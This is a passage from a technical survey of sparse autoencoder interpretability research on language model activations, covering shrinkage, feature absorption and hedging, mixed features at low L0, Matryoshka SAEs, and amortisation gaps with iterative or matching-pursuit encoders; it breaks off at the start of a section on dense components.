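Artificial data allows a sharper test, because the researcher knows each feature's true strength a and can compare it with the rebuilt strength f. Fitting a as a linear function of f, on tokens where the latent is active, should give different results for different causes:

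| Cause | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 1 | λ/2 |
| All strengths 10% too small | 1.11 | 0 |
| Noisy encoder that makes the best linear estimate | 1 | 0 |

Fitting f as a function of a instead would make noise look like shrinkage. Suppose a feature's strength has a variance of 4, and interference adds noise with a variance of 1. The linear estimate with the smallest squared error then rises by only 0.8 for each unit of true strength. Wright and Sharkey note that this effect, known as regression dilution, does not depend on the sparsity penalty. They expected it to be worse for rare features, whose latents respond to interference a larger share of the time.

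### Does Gemma Scope still have shrinkage?

Engels and colleagues found that the outputs of Gemma Scope's SAEs are about 10% shorter than the original activations, even though these are JumpReLU SAEs. But an output can also be short because the SAE missed a feature. Suppose an activation is (4, 3), which has length 5. An SAE that returns (4, 0) has missed one feature and reproduced the other exactly. An SAE that returns (3.2, 2.4) has found both features but made each 20% too weak. Both outputs have length 4, but γ is 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

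Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues show that any imperfect SAE with γ = 1 produces outputs that are too short on average:

mean of ‖x̂‖² = mean of ‖x‖² − mean of ‖x − x̂‖²

An output with 90% of the original length has 81% of the squared length, so an SAE without any shrinkage would be about 10% short if its squared error were 19% of the activations' squared length. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained variance on the curve given earlier is 22 to 31%, depending on the SAE's width. The two percentages have different denominators, since variance is measured after subtracting the average activation, but omissions alone could plausibly account for the whole deficit.

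Uniform shrinkage could not account for the error. If an SAE returned 0.9x for an activation x, its output would be 10% too short, but the squared error would be only 1% of the activation's squared length.

The direction of the error leads to the same conclusion. The linear map's predictions of the error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so only about a quarter of their squared length lies along it. Uniform shrinkage would give a cosine similarity of 1. Uneven shrinkage would lower it somewhat, but probably not to 0.5. For example, if half the active features always have a strength of 0.5 and the other half 2, subtracting the same amount from each produces an error with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the activation.

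### Shrinkage in work since 2025

Recent papers mostly treat shrinkage as a known fault of L1 SAEs, separate from their other problems. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tuned existing SAEs on KL divergence and suggests that shrinkage is one reason ReLU SAEs benefited more than TopK SAEs.

One remedy is to penalize increases in strength less when a latent is already strong. A method called p-annealing does this by replacing the L1 penalty with the sum of each latent's strength raised to a power p, which falls from 1 towards 0 during training. At p = 0.5, a small increase in strength adds a quarter as much to the penalty for a latent at 4 as for a latent at 0.25, whereas under L1 it adds the same amount for both. *Aligned Training* (2026) combined p-annealing with a method that corrects mismatches between encoder and decoder directions. On Pythia-160M, p-annealing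 alone left about 27% of latents dead, while the combination left almost none.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps an L1 penalty but weights it separately for each latent, with lower weights for latents that are usually strong. The weight has a minimum, such as 0.1, so some shrinkage remains. In the one-latent example, that weight would reduce the loss of strength from 0.2 to 0.02. Even a uniform L1 penalty does not always worsen reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan added one to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the FVU outside the dominant direction stayed at about 0.139.

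Interference between features may also weaken latents. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a solution for SAEs in which features that overlap with many others shrink more, and some vanish. If this happens in language models, changing the penalty may not be enough to prevent it.

Strengths may also be wrong in more complicated ways than being uniformly too small. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed function σ in trained SAEs with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, shared by all latents, then retrained the whole SAE at the same L0. Reconstruction improved for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on three language models. For the ReLU SAEs, a control with the new function frozen showed that most of the improvement came from training the function. The JumpReLU and TopK results suggest that strengths are also wrong in those designs,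 although retraining the encoder and decoder could account for some of the improvement.

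## Does the limit on active latents make the dictionary learn mixed features?

A limit on active latents makes SAEs learn mixed features, because a latent that combines two features uses one of the allowed active latents instead of two. Experiments where the true features are known show this effect clearly when the features are correlated. Mixing usually reduces the error that the limit causes, so an SAE with the true directions can have a larger reconstruction error than one with wrong directions.

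### One latent for two features

Suppose features p and c have perpendicular directions of length 1, and c occurs only with p. For example, p could be "starts with S" and c the word "short". An SAE with the true directions needs two active latents to reconstruct p + c, but a single latent with the direction m = (p + c)/√2 can reconstruct it exactly.

However, the mixed latent fixes the ratio between the two features. For the activation p + 0.5c, its best strength is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, which gives an output of 0.75p + 0.75c. The squared error is 0.125, or 10% of the activation's squared length.

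The table gives the squared error for an SAE with latents for p and c, and for one with latents for p and m.

| Activation | p and c, one active | p and m, one active | Either pair, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p + c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p + 0.5c | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

With one active latent, the mixed dictionary reconstructs all three activations at least as well as the other dictionary. With two, both dictionaries reconstruct them exactly, since the mixed one can form p + 0.5c as 0.5p + 0.5(p + c). A sparsity penalty would still favour the mixed dictionary, which needs only one latent for p + c.

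The same thing can happen to features that also occur separately. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes SAEs that have one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle", which can give the same reconstruction with a lower L0. But when the features often occur apart, such combinations need extra active latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine a vocabulary with the word "sidewalktree" but no word for a tree. Describing a tree alone would take a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so the combined word would not reduce the number of words needed.

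### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features like p and c, where a "child" feature never occurs without its "parent". They found that when the child is present, the parent's latent often stays inactive and the child's latent supplies the parent's direction as well, an effect they call absorption.

Their proof uses a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption). The parent's latent reads p − δc from the activation and writes p. The child's latent reads c and writes c + δp. On p + c, their strengths are 1 − δ and 1, so the output is

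(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average sum of the latent strengths is

P(p without c) + (2 − δ) × P(p with c)

This sum falls as δ rises, so an L1 penalty favours full absorption. If p occurs on 25% of tokens and c on 5%, full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. In this proof, the child's decoder direction gets longer as δ rises, but absorption would still reduce the penalty if that length were fixed at 1.

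The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent). When the parent's strength varied, absorption became partial. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent activated at only 0.22, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. With that latent off, the SAE can't adjust the parent separately from the child, so any further drop in the parent's strength produces an error.

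In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the feature. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

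To measure absorption more widely, they used a test that other papers have since adopted:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses labelled activations, to recognise each first letter.
2. Find the SAE's latents for that letter, and the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents activates.
3. Estimate how much each active latent on those tokens contributes to the model's spelling of the first letter.
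4. Count a case of absorption if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction partly matches the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for other models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The rate is probably an underestimate, because the test misses cases where the parent latent is active but too weak and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) also found weakened parent latents. When parent and child latents were both active, the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger.

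A strong sparsity penalty can also make an SAE keep the parent and lose the children. *HiPACE* (2026) compares a code that uses only the parent's direction with one that preserves the differences between k active children. If each difference has length α, the first code saves k − 1 latents but leaves a squared error of kα². With a penalty of λ per active latent, it is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

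For three children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. This form of absorption always increases the reconstruction error, unlike the one in the proof above.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. If the dictionary is too narrow to have both, the one available latent may blend the features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and attribute it to the squared error rather than the sparsity penalty.

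In one of their examples, p occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with c on 10%, and the SAE has a single latent. Its loss is lowest when the latent is a mixture, and adding an L1 penalty does not change which mixture is best. The optimum works out to p + 0.30c, scaled to length 1:

| Latent's direction | Error on p | Error on p + c | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
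| p + 0.30c | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

Hedging reduces the average error by 30%, but it adds an error to every token that contains only p. If the two frequencies are swapped, the best direction is about p + 0.85c, and the average error falls from 0.30 to 0.046.

Hedging requires only that the features be correlated. When c was less common with p than without it, the latent learned p minus some of c. When c was more common with p but also occurred alone, a strong L1 penalty prevented mixing, because a mixed latent would have activated more often. When the features were independent, the latent learned p correctly, but the decoder's offset b included c at its average strength of 0.2.

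To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on 250 million tokens. They then added 64 latents to a copy of each SAE and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. They used the decoder because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

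In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. In a separate test that added one latent, the new latent responded to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Hedging should be strongest in this kind of parent-child relationship.

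### When L0 is too low

A dictionary with enough latents for every feature can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial activations with 50 perpendicular features, about 11 of them active at a time. The features had random correlations, and each was active with a probability between 0.05 and 0.345. A BatchTopK SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. When the L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

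An SAE built from the 50 true directions and also limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed directions. The true dictionary does worse because each of its latents can reconstruct just one feature, so it omits every active feature beyond the limit. A mixed latent also reconstructs part of the features that usually occur with its main one.

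Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that training moves away from the true directions in this situation. Suppose that latent i is active and feature j is present, but the limit excludes latent j. Adding a small amount ε of feature j's direction to latent i changes the average squared error at the rate

−2 × P × (average of fᵢfⱼ)

P is the probability of this situation, and the average is over the tokens where it occurs. The rate is negative, so the error falls. Adding ε also causes errors on other tokens, but these are proportional to ε², so they are negligible when ε is small. In an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started from the true directions did move away from them when its L0 was 1.8.

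The proof applies to an SAE without offsets and implies positive mixing between any features that occur together. But in the five-feature experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The offset b probably explains the difference. It can supply the average amount of an omitted feature, so mixing helps only if the feature is more or less common than usual when the latent is active.

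An SAE that starts training with too low an L0 may not fully recover when the L0 is later corrected. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training still had many wrong directions at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features. An L0 that stays too high also produces mixed latents, although many latents remain correct.

Correlation is not the only cause of wrong directions, since most SAEs in the *Sanity Checks* experiment failed to find independent features too.

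### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

The obvious remedy for a low L0 is to raise it, but that leaves more active latents to interpret on each token. It also does not eliminate absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found at every L0 they tested. A narrower dictionary would have less absorption but more hedging.

Matryoshka SAEs take a different approach. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in nested groups, such as the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to 65,536. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, and the loss is the sum of all the groups' squared errors:

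L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the group sizes m

Suppose the smallest group contains a latent for p but none for c. If the p latent turned off on p + c, the group's squared error would rise from 1 to 2. This extra loss discourages absorption, so general features tend to go into the small groups and specific features into the latents outside them.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs compared with BatchTopK SAEs as follows:

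| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer with five groups. At higher L0 values, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK reconstructions did, despite the larger squared error.

Matryoshka SAEs also bring back hedging, because the smallest group acts like a very narrow SAE. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, whereas absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked best on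 several tests. Higher weights worked better on one test, and the researchers could not explain why. They also showed that a single set of weights cannot always balance both faults for every feature.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* reports that Matryoshka SAEs don't remove the weaker form of absorption either, and suggests that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents and children might be more useful. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says the nested loss doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn the same features in different training runs or at different L0 values. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to losses that treat each token separately, and adds a term that encourages latents to be used consistently across tokens. It reports less absorption without worse reconstruction.

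A much wider dictionary may also help, although the absorption results suggest the opposite. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs with a suitable L0 recover more of the model's true features, both parents and children, as they get wider. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest widths, and some parents that had disappeared at medium widths came back. These results are evidence against the view that wider dictionaries only split features into smaller pieces, but they may not hold for the activations of individual tokens, where absorption increased between 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

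### Testing for mixed features

The most direct way to test whether L0 is too low is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and compare their decoder directions. A latent that combines p and c equally at a low L0 should be replaced at a higher L0 by separate latents for p and c, each with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the old direction. If a direction stays the same across the range, the limit is probably not distorting it.

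Chanin and Garriga-Alonso summarise each dictionary by the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of its directions. Mixing features raises this number because latents that contain some of the same feature point in more similar directions. On the artificial activations, the number was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They repeated the sweep on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with SAEs of 32,768 latents. The similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect a concept also did best near that value. Most public SAEs in their survey had an L0 below 100, which suggests that mixed latents are common. Engels and colleagues based their estimate of an error floor on Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 of about 60, so those SAEs may well have mixed latents too.

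The test is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, some latents seemed to activate too often and others too rarely, so no single value may suit them all. Latents can also have similar directions because several of them cover one curved feature. The best value also depends on the task. In Gemma Scope, the clearest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 100.

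Artificial data with planted correlations lets researchers compare an SAE's latents directly with the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to parent-child hierarchies, and about 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

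They scored each latent on how well it detects its closest feature, using F1, which is 1 if the latent activates on exactly the samples that contain the feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, even though their reconstructions were relatively poor. Linear probes trained on labelled data for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features more accurately. When the researchers strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs explained more of the variance but their F1 fell slightly, as we would expect if SAEs reduce their error by mixing correlated features.

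### Do mixed features raise the reconstruction error?

In the experiment with 50 features, the error comes from the limit on active latents, and mixing features reduces it. The true dictionary has no error when it can use all the latents it needs. Limiting it to an average of 5 active latents raises the error to 4.88, and mixing lowers that by 44%, to 2.73.

The Matryoshka results suggest that absorption also lowers reconstruction error in a language model. Reducing the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 increased the unexplained variance from 28% to 30%. This is only a rough estimate of absorption's effect, since the nested loss also increases hedging. But it suggests that absorption is not a major source of the 28% of variance that BatchTopK SAEs leave unexplained.

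Low error is even less informative when L0 is too high. In a small artificial network, Bal found that a TopK SAE with 4 active latents recovered all of the features, while one with 13 recovered only 11% of them, even though its error was about 1/34 as large. The activations had 8 dimensions, so 13 latents could reconstruct them closely without matching the features' directions.

The error that remains after mixing is systematic. If p has strength s, c has strength t, and only the mixed latent m is active, the error is

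e = ½(s − t)(p − c)

The reconstruction error from a mixed latent is zero when its two features are equally strong and grows as their strengths diverge. An SAE with mixed latents should therefore do worst on tokens where features that usually occur together appear in unusual proportions.

As long as the same latent is active, this error is also a linear function of the activation, so it is another linear error not caused by absent features.

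## Is the encoder too simple to find the best code?

A standard SAE encoder cannot find the best code for every activation, even when the dictionary contains exactly the right directions. But in language models, better encoders have removed only a modest part of the reconstruction error. Searching for better codes in trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B lowered the FVU by 3 to 5%. An SAE trained with an iterative encoder on Pythia-160M had 11% less squared error than a TopK SAE.

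### Reading out a code and searching for one

The encoder computes each latent from its own weighted sum of the activation's entries, without adjusting for what the other latents already reconstruct.

Finding the best code for a given dictionary D is a different problem. Leaving out the decoder's offset, it is to choose the z that minimizes

‖x − Dz‖², with at most K nonzero entries in z

One could find the best code by trying every set of K latents and fitting the strengths each time, but a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 10¹⁷¹ sets of 60. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every dictionary. Practical algorithms build a code step by step and may miss the best one.

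An SAE avoids searching for the best code for each activation by training one encoder and using it on all of them. This is called amortised inference, because the computation used for training is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is the difference between the error of the encoder's code and that of the best equally sparse code for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

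### Three directions in a plane

Suppose that activations have two entries, x and y, and that there are three features whose directions are 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

At most two features are active at once, and their strengths are never negative. If an activation lies between d₁ and d₂, solving (x, y) = a·d₁ + b·d₂ gives a = x + y/√3. Between d₁ and d₃, the sign of y is reversed. Between d₂ and d₃, the strength of d₁ is zero. The exact strength of d₁ is therefore

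max(0, x + |y|/√3)

The encoder has to produce this with a single readout, px + qy + c, followed by a ReLU. Four activations are enough to show that it can't:

| Activation | Coordinates | Correct strength of d₁ | Readout before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | p + c |
| d₁ + d₂ | (1/2, √3/2) | 1 | p/2 + (√3/2)q + c |
| d₁ + d₃ | (1/2, −√3/2) | 1 | p/2 − (√3/2)q + c |
| d₂ | (−1/2, √3/2) | 0 | −p/2 + (√3/2)q + c |

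A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the first three readouts must equal 1. Adding the second and third gives p + 2c = 2. Since p + c = 1, c = 1 and p = 0, and then q = 0. The readout is then 1 everywhere, including on d₂, where it should be zero or less. JumpReLU and TopK don't help, because they also don't change the values they keep.

This error can be calculated for the three single features and the three pairs, all at strength 1. An encoder that activates only the correct latents has the lowest error when it makes the single features about 15% too strong and the pairs about 23% too weak. The mean squared error is then about 0.04, or 4% of the variance, although the dictionary allows a perfect reconstruction.

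The encoder can remove this error by activating more latents, even if it doesn't find the right code. If each latent's readout is ⅔(dᵢ·x) + ⅔, the activation d₁ produces strengths of 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The three directions sum to zero, so the output is exactly d₁, even though two of the active latents stand for absent features. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that a correct dictionary and an exact reconstruction do not guarantee the correct strengths. A weak encoder can therefore raise L0 instead of the reconstruction error.

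### The proof and its limits

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap exists whenever there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. For an encoder without offsets, the argument runs as follows:

1. When only feature i is active, latent i must read its strength correctly, and every other latent must read zero or less.
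2. When features i and j are both active, the readouts are the sums of the readouts for each feature alone. Latent i is still correct only if feature j adds exactly zero to it.
3. The same is true for every pair, so each feature must affect only its own latent. With N features, this requires N independent readouts.
4. All the readouts are weighted sums of the activation's M entries, so at most M of them can be independent. Since N is larger than M, the encoder must get some codes wrong.

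The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is on typical activations. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt note that earlier work proved simple encoders can succeed with high probability on suitable random codes if they start close to the right dictionary. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

The results by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng from the first section suggest that the gap could matter in practice. With 60 of 16,384 features active, the formula for unrestricted decoding gives about 340 dimensions, and the formula for accurate linear readouts gives about 35,000. Gemma 2 9B's activations fall in between, with fewer than 5,000 dimensions. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so this only shows that a large gap is possible.

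O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt also measured the gap on artificial activations with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They gave each method the true dictionary and measured how well the feature strengths it found correlated with the true ones. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and optimizing each code separately scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which alternates between searching for codes and improving the dictionary, recovered the strengths more than 10% better than an SAE.

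### Replacing the encoder with a search

In 2024, Lewis Smith tested what happens when one keeps a trained SAE's dictionary, discards its encoder and searches for a new code for each activation. This is called inference-time optimisation. Smith used an existing algorithm called gradient pursuit, adapted so that strengths cannot be negative:

1. Start with no active latents. The residual r is the activation itself, minus any decoder offset.
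2. Take the dot product of r with every latent's direction, and add the latent with the largest one to the active set.
3. Form a vector v from the dot products of the active latents, with zeros elsewhere. Changing the strengths in proportion to v reduces the squared error.
4. Calculate the step size that reduces the error most: λ = (r·Dv) / (Dv·Dv).
5. Add λv to the strengths, set any negative strengths to zero, and recompute the residual.
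6. Return to step 2 until the code has the desired number of latents.

For the activation 2d₁ + d₂ in the three-direction example, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Latent chosen | Strengths of d₁ and d₂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | d₁ | 1.5, 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | d₂ | 1.5, 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.375, 0, −0.375 | d₁ again | 1.875, 0.75 | 0.05 |

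At first, the dot product with d₂ is zero even though the activation contains d₂, because the contribution from d₁ cancels that of d₂. The dot product becomes positive only after the algorithm has subtracted some of d₁. Further rounds bring the estimated strengths closer to the true values of 2 and 1.

An older algorithm, matching pursuit, changes only the strength of the latent it has just chosen. It gives the same result as gradient pursuit in this example, but with three or more active latents, gradient pursuit can correct several strengths at once. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the strengths exactly after each choice, so it would reach 2 and 1 in two rounds. Gradient pursuit approximates that refit with matrix multiplications, which run efficiently on machine learning chips.

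On a one-layer language model, gradient pursuit recovered more of the model's loss at a given L0 than the original encoders did. It also did better than refitting the strengths of the latents the encoder had chosen, so it must also have picked better latents. For one feature Smith examined, gradient pursuit and the encoder gave similar strengths when the feature was strongly present, but their strengths were barely correlated when it was weak. A few manual checks showed no obvious difference in interpretability.

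The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, even when the search was limited to far fewer latents. This fits the evidence in the previous section that training at a low L0 distorts the dictionary's directions, and a search at a low L0 can't repair them afterwards.

### The test on Gemma 2 9B

Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. For each activation, they made the search use exactly as many latents as the original encoder. They then repeated the regression that separates linear from nonlinear error.

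Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, while nonlinear FVU stayed almost the same. An FVU of 0.31 would fall to about 0.30 if the reduction is relative, or to no lower than 0.26 if it is in percentage points. So using gradient pursuit to choose better latents and strengths from the existing dictionary leaves most of the error in place.

The better encoder mainly reduced linear error, which also casts doubt on the accounting model's assumption that introduced error is nonlinear. Engels and colleagues suggest that the search removed "easy" linear errors such as shrinkage. If so, some of the linear error had come from features the SAE already had. Alternatively, the search may have used existing latents to approximate missing features or dense components.

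Gradient pursuit is greedy, so it may miss a better code. One could check this by running it on the SAE's own outputs, which certainly have an exact sparse code in the dictionary. If gradient pursuit reconstructed those outputs almost perfectly, a failed search would be unlikely to explain the remaining error on real activations.

The test is also limited because the dictionary had been trained with the weak encoder. During training, the decoder learns the directions that give the best outputs for the codes it receives. If the encoder keeps confusing two overlapping features, the decoder adapts to the confusion, and a later search must use the resulting directions. The test is therefore little evidence of how low the error would have been with a strong encoder from the start.

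The evidence is mixed on how much the encoder's simplicity matters. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested SAEs on new combinations of known factors and found that the gap between SAEs and classical sparse coding persisted across training set sizes, numbers of latents and sparsity levels. It concluded from controlled experiments, including some that replaced the encoder with a separate iterative search for each sample, that the dictionary was the limiting factor because its directions were substantially wrong. In the artificial data described below, however, a simple encoder learned good directions and only the codes were poor.

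### Training with an iterative encoder

The most direct way around the second limit is to use a stronger encoder throughout training. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with an encoder that revises its code five times:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Sz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b)), starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0

AbsTopK keeps the K entries with the largest absolute values, so strengths can be negative. W is the usual encoder matrix. The extra matrix S lets the latents chosen in one step change the readouts in the next, for instance by cancelling interference.

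They tested it on artificial activations made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. For pairs of training runs, the last column gives the share of latents active in either run that were active in both.

| Encoder | Squared error, artificial | Squared error, Pythia-160M | Agreement between runs, Pythia-160M |
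|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK, one step | 0.318 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| AbsTopK, five steps | 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

Both AbsTopK versions in the table have a penalty that discourages too much overlap between latents that are active together, so comparing them isolates the effect of the extra steps. On the artificial data, those steps removed almost all of the error. The one-step SAE had already learned a good dictionary there, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between directions from different runs. With those directions, orthogonal matching pursuit produced much more consistent codes than the one-step encoder, with an agreement of 0.91 compared with 0.49.

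On Pythia-160M, the extra steps removed only 17% of the error. Artificial activations are exact sparse sums of directions, so a strong enough encoder can reconstruct them almost perfectly. The much smaller gain on real activations suggests that most of their error has another cause, such as missing features or structure that 40 latents cannot represent. Training may also have failed to make full use of the encoder. Nelson and colleagues favour that explanation for why runs agreed less, since the encoder was flexible enough to reach the lowest error.

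An earlier comparison on GPT-2 small gave a gain of similar size. Using activations from layer 9, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt trained an ordinary ReLU SAE and one whose encoder had a hidden layer, both with 16,896 latents. The hidden layer reduced the normalized squared error from 0.061 to 0.055, and L0 from about 36 to 31. They also tried an iterative method with 100 steps per batch. Its error was higher, at 0.070, but it used only about 19 latents after they discarded negligible strengths. Because this method was not well optimized and its code was much sparser, its higher error isn't evidence against searching.

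### Matching-pursuit SAEs

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built matching pursuit into the SAE. Their MP-SAE has no separate encoder matrix. In both training and use, it repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the residual and subtracts that direction's contribution. On four vision models, it explained more variance at a given sparsity than the other SAEs they tested. Each extra step lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, whereas raising K after training can increase a TopK SAE's error.

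Costa and colleagues suggest that MP-SAEs may capture some of the error that Engels and colleagues found in ordinary SAEs. A feature can have its own direction and still be impossible to detect with a single linear readout, as in the three-direction example. Costa and colleagues describe the better reconstructions from MP-SAEs as indirect evidence for this. A more direct test would be to train an MP-SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and see whether its nonlinear FVU is lower than an ordinary SAE's at the same L0.

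In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), David Chanin trained MP-SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 latents and 300 million training tokens. The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations well but scored poorly on SAEBench, according to a later summary he wrote with Garriga-Alonso.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a possible reason in the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, where MP-SAEs again had the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. They reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the same number of features, which forces the features to overlap more. As the overlap increased, MP-SAEs explained more variance while the other SAEs explained less, even though the MP-SAEs' latents matched the true features less and less well. A flexible search can evidently use accidental overlaps between directions to fit an activation without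 identifying the features it contains.

A stronger encoder may lower the error by finding the right features or merely by fitting the activations better. Some researchers also worry that an encoder that runs a long search will find features the language model doesn't use, because the model's own layers can't run such a search to read their inputs. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt reply that activations are produced by many layers of computation, so a simple encoder may be too restrictive. In their GPT-2 experiment, the latents from the encoder with a hidden layer were easier to explain, with a median score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. This is evidence against the fear that stronger encoders must produce uninterpretable latents, but testing whether GPT-2 uses those features would require changing them and observing its output.

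*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) presents another way to avoid training a dictionary with a weak encoder. It builds the dictionary from real activations by going through a dataset and adding those that matching pursuit reconstructs worst with the existing dictionary. The reconstructions are about as good as an SAE's on some language models but generally worse, so a stronger search does not make up for a dictionary with less suitable directions.

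## Do activations contain dense components that a sparse code cannot hold?

Language model activations contain signals present on most tokens, such as the token's position in the text. In the middle layers of many models, a single direction also holds most of the variance. Both can take up active latents that an SAE needs for other features, but researchers have measured this effect well only for the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan handled that direction separately, the error in all other directions fell by a third in Qwen 2.5 7B and by less than 5% in eight other models.

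### How a dense component uses up active latents

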